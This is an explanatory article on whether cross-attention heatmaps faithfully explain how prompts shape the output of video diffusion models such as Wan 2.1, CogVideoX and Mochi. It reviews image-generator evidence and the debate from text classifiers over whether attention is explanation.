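# Attention maps as explanations of video diffusion models

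## How a prompt enters a video diffusion model and what an attention map records

A text-to-video diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a short clip. It starts from random noise and removes the noise over a few dozen passes, leaving a video. Well-known open examples are Wan 2.1 from Alibaba, HunyuanVideo from Tencent, CogVideoX from Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, Mochi 1 from Genmo, and the older AnimateDiff. In all of them, the prompt influences the video mainly through attention layers, where each piece of the video receives information from the words or from other pieces of the video.

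An attention layer computes a large table of numbers between 0 and 1. Anyone who can run the model on their own machine can save this table, select the numbers for one word, and draw them over the frames as a heatmap. The heatmap for "cat" often highlights the cat. Researchers disagree about whether such heatmaps explain how the prompt shaped the video. Much of the disagreement is about what the numbers measure, so this section first follows a prompt through the model.

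Researchers can record attention maps only from models with published weights, so the evidence comes from a handful of models. A good part of it comes from the image generators that video models developed from.

### From the prompt to the frames

The first component is a text encoder, a separate language model that splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Wan 2.1 uses the umT5 encoder and passes on a sequence of 512 vectors (Wan Team at Alibaba, *Wan*, 2025). The encoder processes the whole prompt together, so in "a black cat" the vector in the position of "cat" can contain information about "black". A map for "cat" is therefore strictly a map for one position in the encoder's output, and the content of that position depends on the rest of the prompt.

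On the video side the model works on a latent, a compressed form of the clip. Wan's latent is eight times smaller than the video in height and in width and four times smaller in time, with the first frame kept separate. The model then joins each square of two by two latent cells into one video token. A clip of 1 + T frames with height H and width W becomes

(1 + T/4) × H/16 × W/16

video tokens, so that one token stands for a patch of 16 by 16 pixels over four frames. For 81 frames at 1280 × 720 pixels this comes to 21 × 45 × 80, or 75,600 tokens. When the model generates a new clip there is no video to compress, and the latent starts out as random numbers in the right shape.

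The network learns to get from those random numbers to a video by practising on real clips. In Wan's training, the developers take the latent of a real clip, x₁, and pure noise, x₀, and mix them in a proportion t between 0 and 1:

x_t = t·x₁ + (1 − t)·x₀

The difference x₁ − x₀ is the direction from the noise to the clip. The network is trained to predict this direction from the mixture, the prompt vectors and t, with squared error as the loss. To generate a clip, the network repeatedly predicts a direction from the current latent, and a sampling routine moves the latent a little way along it. Wan typically takes about 50 of these denoising steps. CogVideoX uses an older scheme with a different prediction target. In both models, every step runs all the layers again and produces a new set of attention weights.

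Wan, HunyuanVideo and Mochi also rely on classifier-free guidance, a procedure that makes the output follow the prompt more closely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, developed it on images with class labels. During training they replaced the label at random with an empty one, so that a single network learned to denoise both with and without the condition. At each step of generation the network then runs twice on the same latent, and the sampler combines the two predictions:

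guided = (1 + w) · (prediction with prompt) − w · (prediction without prompt)

*Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) gives the same rule in a form that is easier to read, with s = 1 + w:

guided = without prompt + s · (with prompt − without prompt)

Suppose that for one number in the latent the network predicts 0.6 with the prompt and 0.4 without it. At s = 4.5 the guided value is 0.4 + 4.5 × 0.2 = 1.3, so guidance has increased the difference made by the prompt from 0.2 to 0.9. According to the textbook treatment in *Generative Models* (2026), guidance improves the match between sample and prompt but reduces the diversity of the samples.

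This procedure complicates the reading of attention maps. The word "cat" is present only in the pass with the prompt, so a word map comes from that pass alone. But the amplified difference between the two passes moves the latent, and no single attention map records that difference. The Wan Team also noticed that the two outputs become notably similar in the later steps, so a word map from one of those steps could be crisp even though the prompt hardly changes the prediction. *HunyuanVideo* (2024) describes training a student network to reproduce the combined output in a single pass, which made generation about 1.9 times faster. A researcher can then record only one set of attention weights, which includes the effect of guidance without separating it from the rest.

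After the last denoising step, a decoder expands the latent into pixels. The decoder uses only the latent, so the prompt can affect the video only before this point.

### What one attention weight measures

An attention layer computes

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

In the simplest case, cross-attention, video tokens gather information from prompt tokens. The query matrix Q has one row for each video token, while the key matrix K and the value matrix V have one row for each prompt token. The layer computes all three by multiplying the tokens' vectors by matrices learned in training. The product QKᵀ contains a score for each pair of video and prompt tokens, which is high when the query and key point in similar directions. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in each key, keeps the scores in a moderate range.

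For each video token, the softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. Each video token's weights across the prompt tokens therefore add up to exactly 1. A word's map is one column of the attention matrix, which holds the weights for that word at every position in the picture, as *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) explains for an image model. The weights in a column have no fixed total. A bright spot in the map for "cat" therefore records that "cat" received a large share of the weight there relative to the other prompt tokens. If a user adds a word to the prompt, every other map can change, because the same total of 1 is now spread over more tokens.

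The weights are also only part of the formula, which multiplies them by V. The video token therefore receives the sum of the prompt tokens' value vectors, each scaled by its weight. A small example with invented numbers illustrates this, using one video token, the prompt "a cat runs", and value vectors with two entries.

| Prompt token | Score | Weight | Value vector | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
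| a | 1.95 | 0.70 | (0.02, 0.01) | (0.014, 0.007) |
| cat | 0.69 | 0.20 | (3, 1) | (0.60, 0.20) |
| runs | 0 | 0.10 | (−1, 4) | (−0.10, 0.40) |

The layer's output for this video token is the sum of the last column, (0.514, 0.607). Without the contribution of "a", the sum would be (0.50, 0.60), which is almost the same. Yet on a heatmap, "a" would be bright at this spot, with a weight of 0.70, and "runs" would be nearly dark, with a weight of 0.10. The vector that "runs" adds to the output is about 26 times as long as the one "a" adds.

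The word "a" adds almost no content to the output, but it reduces the contribution of the other words by absorbing weight. If the layer could not give any weight to "a", the softmax would divide the full 1 between the other two tokens, two thirds to "cat" and one third to "runs", and the output would be (1.67, 2.00), more than three times as large. A map of "a" shows where this reduction happens, but not that it is the reason the map is bright there.

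Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, made the general point and measured it in BERT, a language model. They rewrote the output of attention as a sum of weighted vectors and compared the weights with the lengths of the vectors on 992 excerpts from Wikipedia. The separator token, which marks the end of a passage and carries little meaning, received very large weights but contributed little to the output. Across its occurrences, weight and vector length were negatively correlated (rank correlation −0.69). For ordinary tokens the correlation was close to zero (−0.06), and vector lengths were typically between 0.78 and 1.22 times the average. On that evidence, the invented example is extreme, and the weights are less misleading for most words in BERT. In the video model Mochi, *Analysis of Attention in Video Diffusion Transformers* (Wen, Wu and colleagues,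 2025) also found tokens with large weights and short value vectors, though these were video tokens rather than words.

A heatmap also does not show that the query is computed from the video token's current state. Once the latent contains something like a cat, the video tokens in that region may well produce queries that match the key of "cat", and the map will show high weights there. The same weight could mean that the word is causing the network to generate a cat there, or that it recognises a cat that earlier steps and other layers have already produced.

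### Three designs

The models differ in where this operation sits, and a word map means something slightly different in each.

*AnimateDiff* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2023) has the oldest design. It adds movement to Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose denoising network is a U-Net. The U-Net shrinks the latent picture through several resolutions and enlarges it again, applying self-attention among the picture's positions and cross-attention to the prompt along the way. AnimateDiff keeps these layers and applies them to each frame separately. Among them it inserts a motion module, a stack of self-attention layers that connects each position only with the same position in the other frames. The motion module does not use prompt tokens. A word map from AnimateDiff is therefore a series of independent image maps, one for each frame, and a verb such as "jumps" can affect the movement only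 through the changes cross-attention makes to individual frames.

Splitting space from time this way saves computation, but when a person's head moves between two frames, the head in the later frame cannot gather information directly from the head in the earlier one. The information has to travel through patches of background instead (Yang, Teng and colleagues, 2024, *CogVideoX*).

Newer models replace the U-Net with a diffusion transformer, a uniform stack of layers over one long sequence of tokens. In Wan 2.1, each layer first runs self-attention over the video tokens of all frames together, then cross-attention from the video tokens to the prompt, then a small network that processes each token separately. The prompt vectors stay the same across layers, and each layer applies its own key and value matrices to them. Wen and colleagues chose Wan for one experiment because they could alter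 the attention among video tokens without changing the attention to the text. The constant prompt vectors also help with word maps, because the column for "cat" refers to the same vector in all 30 layers of the smaller Wan model.

CogVideoX, HunyuanVideo and Mochi use joint attention, which runs a single attention operation over one sequence of prompt and video tokens. Nam, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Temporal Correspondences from Video Diffusion Transformers*, divide the resulting attention map into four regions: attention within a frame, between frames, between text and frames, and within the text. CogVideoX normalises text and video tokens separately because their vectors differ in scale, but otherwise treats them alike. HunyuanVideo has 20 blocks with separate parameters for text and video, followed by 40 blocks that share them. According to Genmo's model page for *Mochi 1*,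 Mochi has 48 layers with 24 heads each and attends over 44,520 video tokens and 256 text tokens.

In Wan's cross-attention, each video token divides a total weight of 1 among the prompt tokens alone. In Mochi, it divides that weight among 44,776 video and prompt tokens, and an even split would give the entire prompt 0.6 percent. A value of 0.05 for one word would be unremarkable in Wan and striking in Mochi, so the brightness of maps can't be compared across the two designs. Joint attention also lets the prompt tokens gather information from the video. By the middle of the stack, the token in the position of "cat" contains information from the video as well as from the encoder, and its map may partly reflect that. A word's map could now show either the weights that video tokens give to the word or the weights that the word gives to video tokens. Weights of the second kind lie along one row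 of the table and share a total of 1, while each weight of the first kind comes from a different row. From here on, "word map" means the first kind.

HunyuanVideo also uses the prompt in a way that bypasses the attention table. A second encoder, CLIP, summarizes the prompt as a single vector, which the model adds to the signal that carries the current noise level to each block. Word maps can't show how this vector affects the video.

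### From weights to a word map

The standard method for making word maps comes from image generation. In *What the DAAM*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022) wanted to know which parts of an image each word influences, and they first considered two more direct methods. One was to use gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input, but this would have required a separate backward computation through all the denoising steps for every pixel. The other was to alter the input slightly and look at what changed, but in their pilot runs even minor alterations produced a significantly different image, which made attribution difficult. They used attention weights instead, which were already available and lay between 0 and 1.

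Their procedure, DAAM, was built for the U-Net of Stable Diffusion, whose layers work at different resolutions. It enlarges the weights for a word from every layer to the size of the image by smooth interpolation, and then adds them up:

D_k[x, y] = Σ F_k[x, y], summed over all heads, layers and denoising steps

Here F_k[x, y] is the enlarged weight that position (x, y) gives to word k. Dividing by the number of terms turns the sum into an average without altering the picture. To get a sharp outline, Tang and colleagues keep the pixels whose value reaches some fraction of the map's own maximum, for example 0.4. Because the threshold is relative, a word that receives little weight everywhere still gets an outline that looks as definite as that of a word with a lot of weight.

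Cole and Grierson (2025), in *Attention of a Kiss*, applied this kind of map to video, using the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1. They wrapped each cross-attention layer in code that copies the weights to memory while the model generates. The stored array has five axes: denoising step, layer, head, prompt token, and position in the flattened sequence of video tokens. Because the data are so large, they chose the words to track before each run. To draw a map, they fold the flat sequence back into a grid of time, height and width, then enlarge it to the dimensions of the finished clip using the ratios between video and latent, which are eight in space and four in time. Since each token spans two latent cells in height and width, the map cannot show detail finer than 16 by 16 pixels and four frames, even if it looks smooth after enlargement.

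The model has 30 layers with 12 heads each, so it produces 360 maps per word at every denoising step. Cole and Grierson used 15 steps, which gives 5,400 head maps for one word in one clip. They also stored an average over the heads of each layer (30 × 15 = 450 maps) and an average over everything within each step (15 maps), bringing the total to 5,865 per tracked word. They report 93,840 maps across all their runs, exactly 16 times this number, which is what eight tracked words with two random seeds each would give. Their viewing tool displays the 15 step averages in a row by default.

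Each of those 15 pictures is an average of 360 maps, and averaging discards most of the differences between them. Suppose that at some spot 36 of the 360 heads give the word a weight of 0.50 and the others give it 0.01. The average is 0.059. The picture would look the same there if all 360 heads gave the word 0.059, so it can't show whether a tenth of the heads respond strongly to the word or all of them respond weakly. Cole and Grierson saw in the single-head view that heads differ a good deal. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026), a study of image generators, drops the plain average for this reason. It scores each head by how strongly that head responds to a given visual concept and builds the map from the relevant heads.

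Averaging attention maps over denoising steps combines early steps, which work on something close to pure noise, with late steps, which work on a nearly finished clip, so the mean describes neither. *A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025) notes that Wan2.2 A14B switches between one denoising network for high noise and another for low noise, so a map averaged over its full run would also blend attention weights from two different networks. Like the individual weights, the average leaves out the value vectors, so a head that passes on a long vector counts the same as one that passes on almost nothing.

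### Plausible and faithful explanations

A map for "cat" that lies over the cat convinces most people who see it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), writing about language models in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process by which the model arrived at its output. The map would need to be faithful to explain the video, but an explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would make better decisions, because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model works.

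Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings of an explanation measure plausibility and cannot establish faithfulness, since a person who could judge whether the explanation matched the model's workings would not need it. They regard a heatmap as a claim that some parts of the input matter more than others. The usual way to test this claim is to erase the parts marked as important and see whether the output changes. They make no exception for attention, which some researchers had considered inherently interpretable. They also warn against demanding perfect faithfulness. Every explanation simplifies, so a critic can always find a case where it goes wrong, and it is more useful to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. Six years later, the field has no agreed way to answer that question. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026),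 a thesis that tests several kinds of explanation, describes faithfulness as an open problem because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results vary with the task and the model.

The test is harder in one respect for video models than for classifiers. A classifier gives a single answer, which either changes or doesn't. A video model produces millions of pixel values over dozens of passes, and judging by the pilot runs of Tang and colleagues, nearly every intervention changes something. A faithful word map therefore has to predict not just that the video will change, but roughly where and how.

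There are three main views of these maps. Some researchers and artists consider word maps usable explanations as they are, because the maps highlight the named things wherever they appear in the clip. Critics argue that attention weights do not explain outputs, drawing on arguments first made about language models, and the "a cat runs" example suggests why. Others accept much of the criticism of raw weights but believe the same layers can yield better maps, computed from what attention passes on instead of from the weights.

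Which view holds up may depend on what a person wants explained. An engineer may ask what causes the result, and whether switching off the heads with the most meaningful-looking maps removes the thing they seem to depict. Where a word's effect is stored is a separate question, because the text encoder can move part of the meaning of "black" into the vector for "cat" before any video token attends to it. Motion is harder to locate, because in AnimateDiff and Wan the frames exchange information in layers that contain no prompt tokens. Someone who asked for a cat and a dog and received two cats will want to know why the prompt failed, and whether they could have learned this from the map for "dog".

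## The case that attention maps show how words shape frames

The argument for reading word maps as explanations starts from the model's design. In Wan 2.1, video tokens receive information from the prompt only through cross-attention, so anything the word "car" contributes to a clip has to pass through an attention weight at some video token, in some head, layer and denoising step. *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) begins its analysis of Wan with cross-attention for this reason. Each video token also has a known place in the picture and in time, so a researcher can lay the weights over the frames without training a second model to interpret them. Cole and Grierson describe attention as one of the few parts of the network that a person can look at directly as a picture, though they don't think it is necessarily the most important part.

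The model's design alone doesn't prove that attention maps show how words shape frames, because a video token that gives no weight to "car" can still get information about the car through self-attention from a video token that does. The argument therefore also needs evidence that the weights for a word affect the frames, and that they do so roughly where the map is bright. Researchers first collected such evidence on image generators.

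### Evidence from image generators

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that changed the weights. Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, worked with Imagen, an image generator from Google. They wanted to edit a picture by editing its prompt, but changing a single word usually produced a completely different picture, even from the same starting noise. Their solution was to run the model on the old and the new prompt side by side. At each denoising step they overwrote the attention weights of the new run with those of the old run, and kept the value vectors of the new prompt:

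output = (weights from the old prompt) · (value vectors from the new prompt)

Changing "lemon cake" to "pumpkin cake" in this way kept the cake's shape and position, and turned the lemons in the corner of the picture into pumpkins. The same noise without the old weights gave a cake with a different geometry. Only the weights differed between these two runs, so they must have carried much of the layout.

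When Hertz and colleagues changed "bicycle" to "car" in the prompt but copied the old attention weights at every step, the model still drew a bicycle. Copying them only in the earlier steps kept the composition but let the model draw a car. In another variant, they copied the weights of just one word, "butterfly", and the butterfly kept its form while its surroundings changed. They also multiplied one word's weights by a number between −2 and 2, which made a ball more or less fluffy, or a mountain more or less snowy.

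The butterfly and fluffy ball examples come closest to showing what readers of word maps assume, that one word's weights control that word's part of the picture. But Hertz and colleagues show only selected examples and give no success rate. Their method also copies the weights of each head and step separately, whereas the heatmap people see is usually an average over all heads and steps. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the full set of weights shapes the layout, but averaging may remove the information that shapes it. Hertz and colleagues also note that they could not use the method to move an object across the image.

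Tang and colleagues tested the averaged maps themselves using DAAM, their method of adding up a word's weights over heads, layers and steps. They generated 100 images with Stable Diffusion 2.0 from captions in COCO, a standard collection of annotated photographs. For another 100 images, they randomly swapped the nouns in the captions to describe unlikely scenes. Two annotators outlined by hand every object named by a countable noun in the prompt. The score, called intersection over union, is the area that the map and the outline share, as a percentage of the total area they cover together.

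| Method | Real captions, 80 classes | Real captions, all nouns | Swapped nouns, 80 classes | Swapped nouns, all nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking the whole image | 20.4 | 21.1 | 19.5 | 19.3 |
| STEGO, trained without outlines | 35.8 | 53.6 | 42.9 | 54.5 |
| DAAM, threshold 0.4 | 64.8 | 60.7 | 60.8 | 58.3 |
| CLIPSeg, trained on outlines | 78.6 | 71.6 | 74.6 | 70.9 |
| Mask2Former, trained on outlines | 84.0 | 32.5 | 80.0 | 36.7 |

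Mask2Former had learned to find objects in the 80 classes, so its score drops sharply on other nouns. DAAM does far better than marking the whole image, even though Stable Diffusion was not trained to outline anything, and it scores only a few points lower on the unlikely scenes. Part of its lead over STEGO comes from being given the word to look for, an advantage that Tang and colleagues point out. CLIPSeg, which is also given the word, scores 10 to 14 points higher than DAAM.

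Comparing maps with outlines only works for things with edges, so Tang and colleagues also asked people to judge maps for other kinds of words. They drew 200 words from each of 14 parts of speech, and three raters scored each map on a five-point scale from "bad" to "excellent". Maps for nouns, verbs and adjectives scored close to "good", and those for numerals and adverbs scored closer to "fair". These scores exclude every word that at least one rater found too abstract to judge, so they cover only words for which a map had a reasonable chance of making sense. Only six parts of speech had enough words left after this exclusion.

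Both tests measure what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility, because a map that merely followed an already drawn cat would score just as well. Tang and colleagues describe the rating study as a demonstration of plausibility, but they also conclude that the outlines prove the method correct, which is more than that test can show. A high score means that the map finds the object, but experiments like the one with the lemon cake are needed to test whether the weights put the object there.

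Imagen and Stable Diffusion are both image generators with a U-Net, so neither result transfers automatically to a diffusion transformer that makes video.

### From pictures to clips

The first attempts on video were discouraging. In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Cross-Attention to Unlock Zero-Shot Editing*, Motamed, Van Gansbeke and Van Gool used ModelScope, an early video model with a U-Net that generates 16-frame clips. For the prompt "a shark swims in the ocean", ModelScope's cross-attention maps were much noisier than Stable Diffusion's, and the shark was visible even in the maps for "in" and "the". When they gave a car the attention weights of a truck, the car followed the truck's path but did not grow to the truck's size, and the picture around it broke up.

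A second technique worked better. For every frame, they drew by hand the map they wanted a word to have, then adjusted the latent during denoising to bring the word's actual map closer to the drawing. This moved a burger from the top left of the frame to the bottom left. A clip of a wolf howling at the moon had come out without a moon, and drawing a map for "moon" made one appear. The technique controlled motion less reliably than size, and objects sometimes stayed where the first frame had put them. These results show that a word's map and its object correspond closely enough to be useful for steering. They are weaker evidence than the lemon cake example that the attention weights cause the object, because the technique changes the latent itself and uses the map only to measure progress.

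Cole and Grierson also simply looked at the maps, but in a newer model, Wan 2.1. They wrote four prompts of increasing difficulty: a black cat in a green field, a cat playing with a ball in front of the Eiffel Tower, a red car driving through mountains, and a romantic kiss between two people. They used two random seeds per prompt, so their 93,840 attention maps come from only eight clips. Each clip had 41 frames and was made with 15 denoising steps and a guidance scale of 4.5.

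The map for "cat" was bright over the cat for the whole clip. When the prompt named three objects, each word's map highlighted the object it named, and the Eiffel Tower was clearly separated from the rest. But the maps for "cat" and "ball" often covered both the cat and the ball. Cole and Grierson suggest that attention follows how the two are related, in this case by playing, more than the outline of either.

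That is possible, but there are more ordinary explanations. The text encoder may already have mixed information about the ball into the vector for "cat". Some attention heads may respond to the cat and others to the ball, so their average would cover both. A paw and a ball that appear in quick succession can also fall into the same video token. Testing a prompt in which a cat sits far from a ball would help to separate these explanations. Tang and colleagues had already found that the maps of similar things, such as a giraffe and a zebra, overlap heavily in still images.

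The map for "car" followed the car across the frame throughout the clip. Its brightness rose and fell even though the car stayed in the picture, and Cole and Grierson saw this pulsing in many of their clips. They suggest that compressing the video in time may cause it, or that their own extraction may be flawed, and they leave the question open. If compression is the cause, the pulses should line up with the groups of four frames that share a token, which would be easy to check. Until someone does, a viewer can rely on the position of the bright area more than on its brightness.

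The last prompt included a concrete word, "kiss", and an abstract one, "romantic". The map for "kiss" was concentrated around the lips and faces, though less sharply than the maps for physical objects. The map for "romantic" spread over the entire scene. This is consistent with a mood affecting light, colour and pose everywhere, but also with the word having no particular effect anywhere.

Cole and Grierson present their observations as a way for artists to build intuition, and explicitly not as proofs about how diffusion works. Some of their maps were noisy or unintelligible, especially for abstract words, and in longer prompts several words highlighted the same region. Unlike Tang and colleagues, they did not measure how well the maps matched the objects, so the evidence for Wan is a set of matches that looked good in a handful of clips.

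### How early the layout becomes visible

Cole and Grierson report that attention maps can reveal a video's composition before the picture is visible, which would make them more than an outline of the finished video. At step 2 of 15, the decoded video still looked like pure noise, but the averaged map already showed the rough composition of the final clip. They take this as a sign that the model fixes the composition almost at once.

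Li and colleagues looked at the same model more closely, using 50 denoising steps and mainly one prompt, in which a basketball falls onto a wooden floor and bounces. In one of the later layers, the map for "basketball" was random at step 1. At step 3 it had several bright spots per frame along the path the ball might take. By about step 5 it had settled on one position in each frame, and at step 7 the path was clear. The share of the word's total weight that fell inside the ball's final position also jumped for many heads at around step 5.

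Jun, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *I'm a Map! Interpretable Motion-Attentive Maps*, seem to contradict this. They discard the early steps. In CogVideoX-5B, also with 50 steps, their maps at steps 0 and 5 contained watermark-like shapes that were absent from the video, and noise blurred the maps until about step 15.

The two results on Wan agree once the step counts are converted into noise levels. Wan's sampler spaces its steps unevenly and spends more of them near pure noise. If u is the share of noise in the latent under an even schedule, the sampler uses

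s·u / (1 + (s − 1)·u)

instead, where s is a setting that Li and colleagues left at its default of 5. The fifth of 50 steps begins at u = 0.92, which becomes 0.983. The second of 15 steps begins at u = 0.933, which becomes 0.986. Assuming the same s in both experiments, they caught the model at practically the same moment, with a latent that was still more than 98 percent noise. Li and colleagues' third step, with its competing spots, comes slightly before that moment. The composition therefore seems to settle very early, but after a short period in which it is still open.

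The difference from Jun and colleagues probably has several causes. CogVideoX uses a different noise schedule from Wan, so step 5 in the two models may not match in noise level. Their maps also compare the attention outputs at different video tokens, so they aren't word maps in the sense used here, and early noise may affect them differently. The main cause is probably that Jun and colleagues wanted clear boundaries, and a map can show that the ball will be at the lower left yet be useless for tracing its edge. They accept the common view that early steps establish the coarse structure and later steps the details. Computing both kinds of map on the same clips at the same noise levels would settle how much each cause matters, but nobody has done this yet.

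It is less clear that the maps run ahead of the picture. Cole and Grierson, like Li and colleagues, compared them with a decoded latent that consisted almost entirely of noise. But the network also predicts a direction at every step, and with the notation from the previous section one can work out from it where the clip is heading:

estimated clip = x_t + (1 − t) · (predicted direction)

Decoding this estimate would probably give a blurred preview with the same rough layout. The fair comparison is between the map and that preview, and the map may not show the layout any earlier.

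A layout can also be visible before it is fixed. Testing whether the early weights matter requires changing them, as Hertz and colleagues did in Imagen. Cole and Grierson (2026), in *AttentionBender*, did this in Wan by distorting the maps during generation. With 10 denoising steps, distortions in the first three altered the layout more often than distortions in the last three, which frequently had little effect. This result supports the importance of the early steps, but it can't confirm a point as exact as step 5 of 50, because the first three of 10 steps cover the same part of the schedule as the first 15 of 50.

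### What people can do with the maps

Cole and Grierson built their viewing tool for artists who want to see inside the model. A user can go from a word's step averages down to a single head. Some heads follow the main object, others follow the background, and many stay flat throughout. They also made video art from the maps, including a piece that shows only the map of "kiss" taking shape out of noise. They offer these works and their own experience with the tool as evidence that it is useful.

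*AttentionBender* treats each attention map as a picture that the user can shift, rotate, enlarge, flip, blur or sharpen before the model multiplies the attention weights by the value vectors. The user can restrict the change to certain words, steps or layers. Cole and Grierson generated 4,560 clips from five prompts and three seeds to learn what each operation does. Shifting the maps of all words to the right moved the main content of the scene to the right. Blurring them smoothed fur and faces but left the composition mostly intact.

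These effects had a consistent direction, which is good evidence that cross-attention in a video model influences where things appear. But they were rarely clean, as subjects smeared or fell apart as the shift grew, and flipping the maps upside down did not produce an upside-down horse. Distorting the map of a single word often changed very little, which counts against reading that map as a record of the word's effect. Here too, the evaluation relies on the judgement of the two artists who made the tool.

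*Compositional Video Generation via Inference-Time Guidance* (2026) describes a small network that learns to recognise how objects are arranged from the way their word maps change over time. For "a dog moves behind a ball", it receives the maps for "dog" and "ball" but none for the words that express the relation. The method uses this network to guide the video model towards the arrangement in the prompt. The maps evidently contain usable information about where objects are going, but this could be true whether they determine that motion or only reflect it.

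The most developed tool for studying maps step by step works on still images. Xiao and Legrady (2026), in *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models*, recorded DAAM maps at each of 30 steps in Stable Diffusion 1.5, for 60 prompts with 16 seeds each. Their interface has a timeline with two curves. One shows the entropy of a word's map, which is high when the weight is spread over the whole picture and low when it is concentrated. The other shows how much the maps change from one step to the next. Users can move a slider along the timeline to see the maps at each step.

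For two words, the interface also shows where both maps are bright and where one is brighter than the other. For the prompt "a red apple on a wooden table", the map for "apple" is concentrated on the fruit, and the map for "table" spreads across the surface beneath it. Xiao and Legrady divide the timeline into four named phases, but they chose the number for convenience and do not claim that the model works in four stages. Users can't type their own prompts, because the system computes everything in advance so that all participants see the same examples.

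Xiao and Legrady tried the interface on eight people with backgrounds in machine learning, visualization or image generation. Median ratings for the timeline, the phase display and help in understanding the process were all at least 4 out of 5. Most participants correctly reported four phases for a picture of a bird on a branch, and many could say roughly when the maps for "bird" and "branch" differed most. The interface showed those answers on screen, so the study tested whether people can read the display. Xiao and Legrady call it a formative pilot and warn that users may mistake the maps for proof of what caused the image. A harder test would compare how well people who used the interface and people who saw only the picture can predict how the picture changes when someone removes a word from the prompt.

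## The case that attention weights do not explain outputs

Anyone who reads a word map as an explanation assumes that words with larger weights affected the result more. Researchers in language processing tested this assumption in 2019, and several concluded that it fails. Most of their models were text classifiers, which assign a label to a passage and are far simpler than video generators. Only some of their objections depend on that simplicity.

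### Tests on text classifiers

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly studied models with three parts. An encoder reads the text in both directions and gives each word a vector that also contains information about the surrounding words. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the attention weights explain the prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should change the prediction.

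They compared the weights with two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how strongly the prediction responds to a tiny change in a word. Leave-one-out measures how much the prediction changes when a word is removed. The figures below are rank correlations, where 1 means both measures rank the words in the same order and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. Where a range is given, it covers the results for the two possible labels.

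| Task | Weights and gradients | Weights and leave-one-out | Weights and gradients, encoder without context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Posts about baseball or hockey | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hospital notes, type of anemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |

Gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed with each other better than either did with attention. The last column comes from a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, and its attention weights agreed with the gradients much better.

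Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's attention weights among its words 100 times. The prediction often barely moved, even when one word had held most of the weight. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In one negative film review, the original heatmap highlighted "waste". An alternative heatmap highlighted "was", but the model's output stayed at 0.01, which is still clearly negative. There were exceptions, such as hospital notes showing that a patient had diabetes. A few words in these notes carried the evidence, and moving weight away from them did change the prediction.

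Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set an item's attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the predicted label changed. In models that usually weighed ten sentences or fewer, removing the sentence with the largest weight changed the label for only about 9 percent of questions from Yahoo Answers and 14 percent of film reviews. They also removed items one after another until the label changed. Removing items in order of attention weight usually took fewer removals than random order, but ordering them by gradient took fewer still. In every model whose encoder mixed in context, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. They concluded that attention is a noisy indicator of importance.

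The simplest account of these results comes from Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*. In such a classifier, the final score can be written as

score = Σ αᵢ · sᵢ

where αᵢ is the weight of word i and sᵢ is the score the model would give if that word had all the weight. Suppose every sᵢ equals 3. Since the weights add up to 1, the final score is 3 whatever the weights are. Tutek and Šnajder found something close to this in ordinary models: the encoder had spread the evidence so widely that most words, taken alone, gave nearly the final prediction. They then trained models to keep each word's vector close to the word itself. On film reviews, shuffling the weights now lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100, by 43.3 points instead of 13.4, while normal performance fell only from 88.3 to 87.1. Whether the weights matter therefore depends a good deal on what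 happens before the attention layer.

### Attention is not not explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but not the conclusion drawn from the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had written new weights directly into a finished model, separately for each text. No trained model had produced those weights, so they did not represent another way a model might have reached its decision. They were also too easy to find, because an average film review in the data has 179 tokens and the model reduces their weighted vectors to a single number, which leaves a lot of freedom in choosing the weights. Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter regard attention as providing *an* explanation, not necessarily the only one, so a second explanation does not make it false.

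They proposed four tests that researchers could run on their own models:

- Give every word the same weight and train the model again. On news articles the F1 score, here on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly changed (0.964 to 0.960), so that task can't settle whether attention explains anything. On diabetes it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- Train the same model from eight random starting points and see how much the weights vary anyway. For patients without diabetes they varied widely, which made the differences found by Jain and Wallace less impressive.
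- Hand the weights to a simpler network that sees each word without its context. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.888 when it learned its own, and 0.700 with weights from an adversary.
- Train that adversary as a complete model, which has to imitate the original's predictions on all texts while its weights move as far away as possible.

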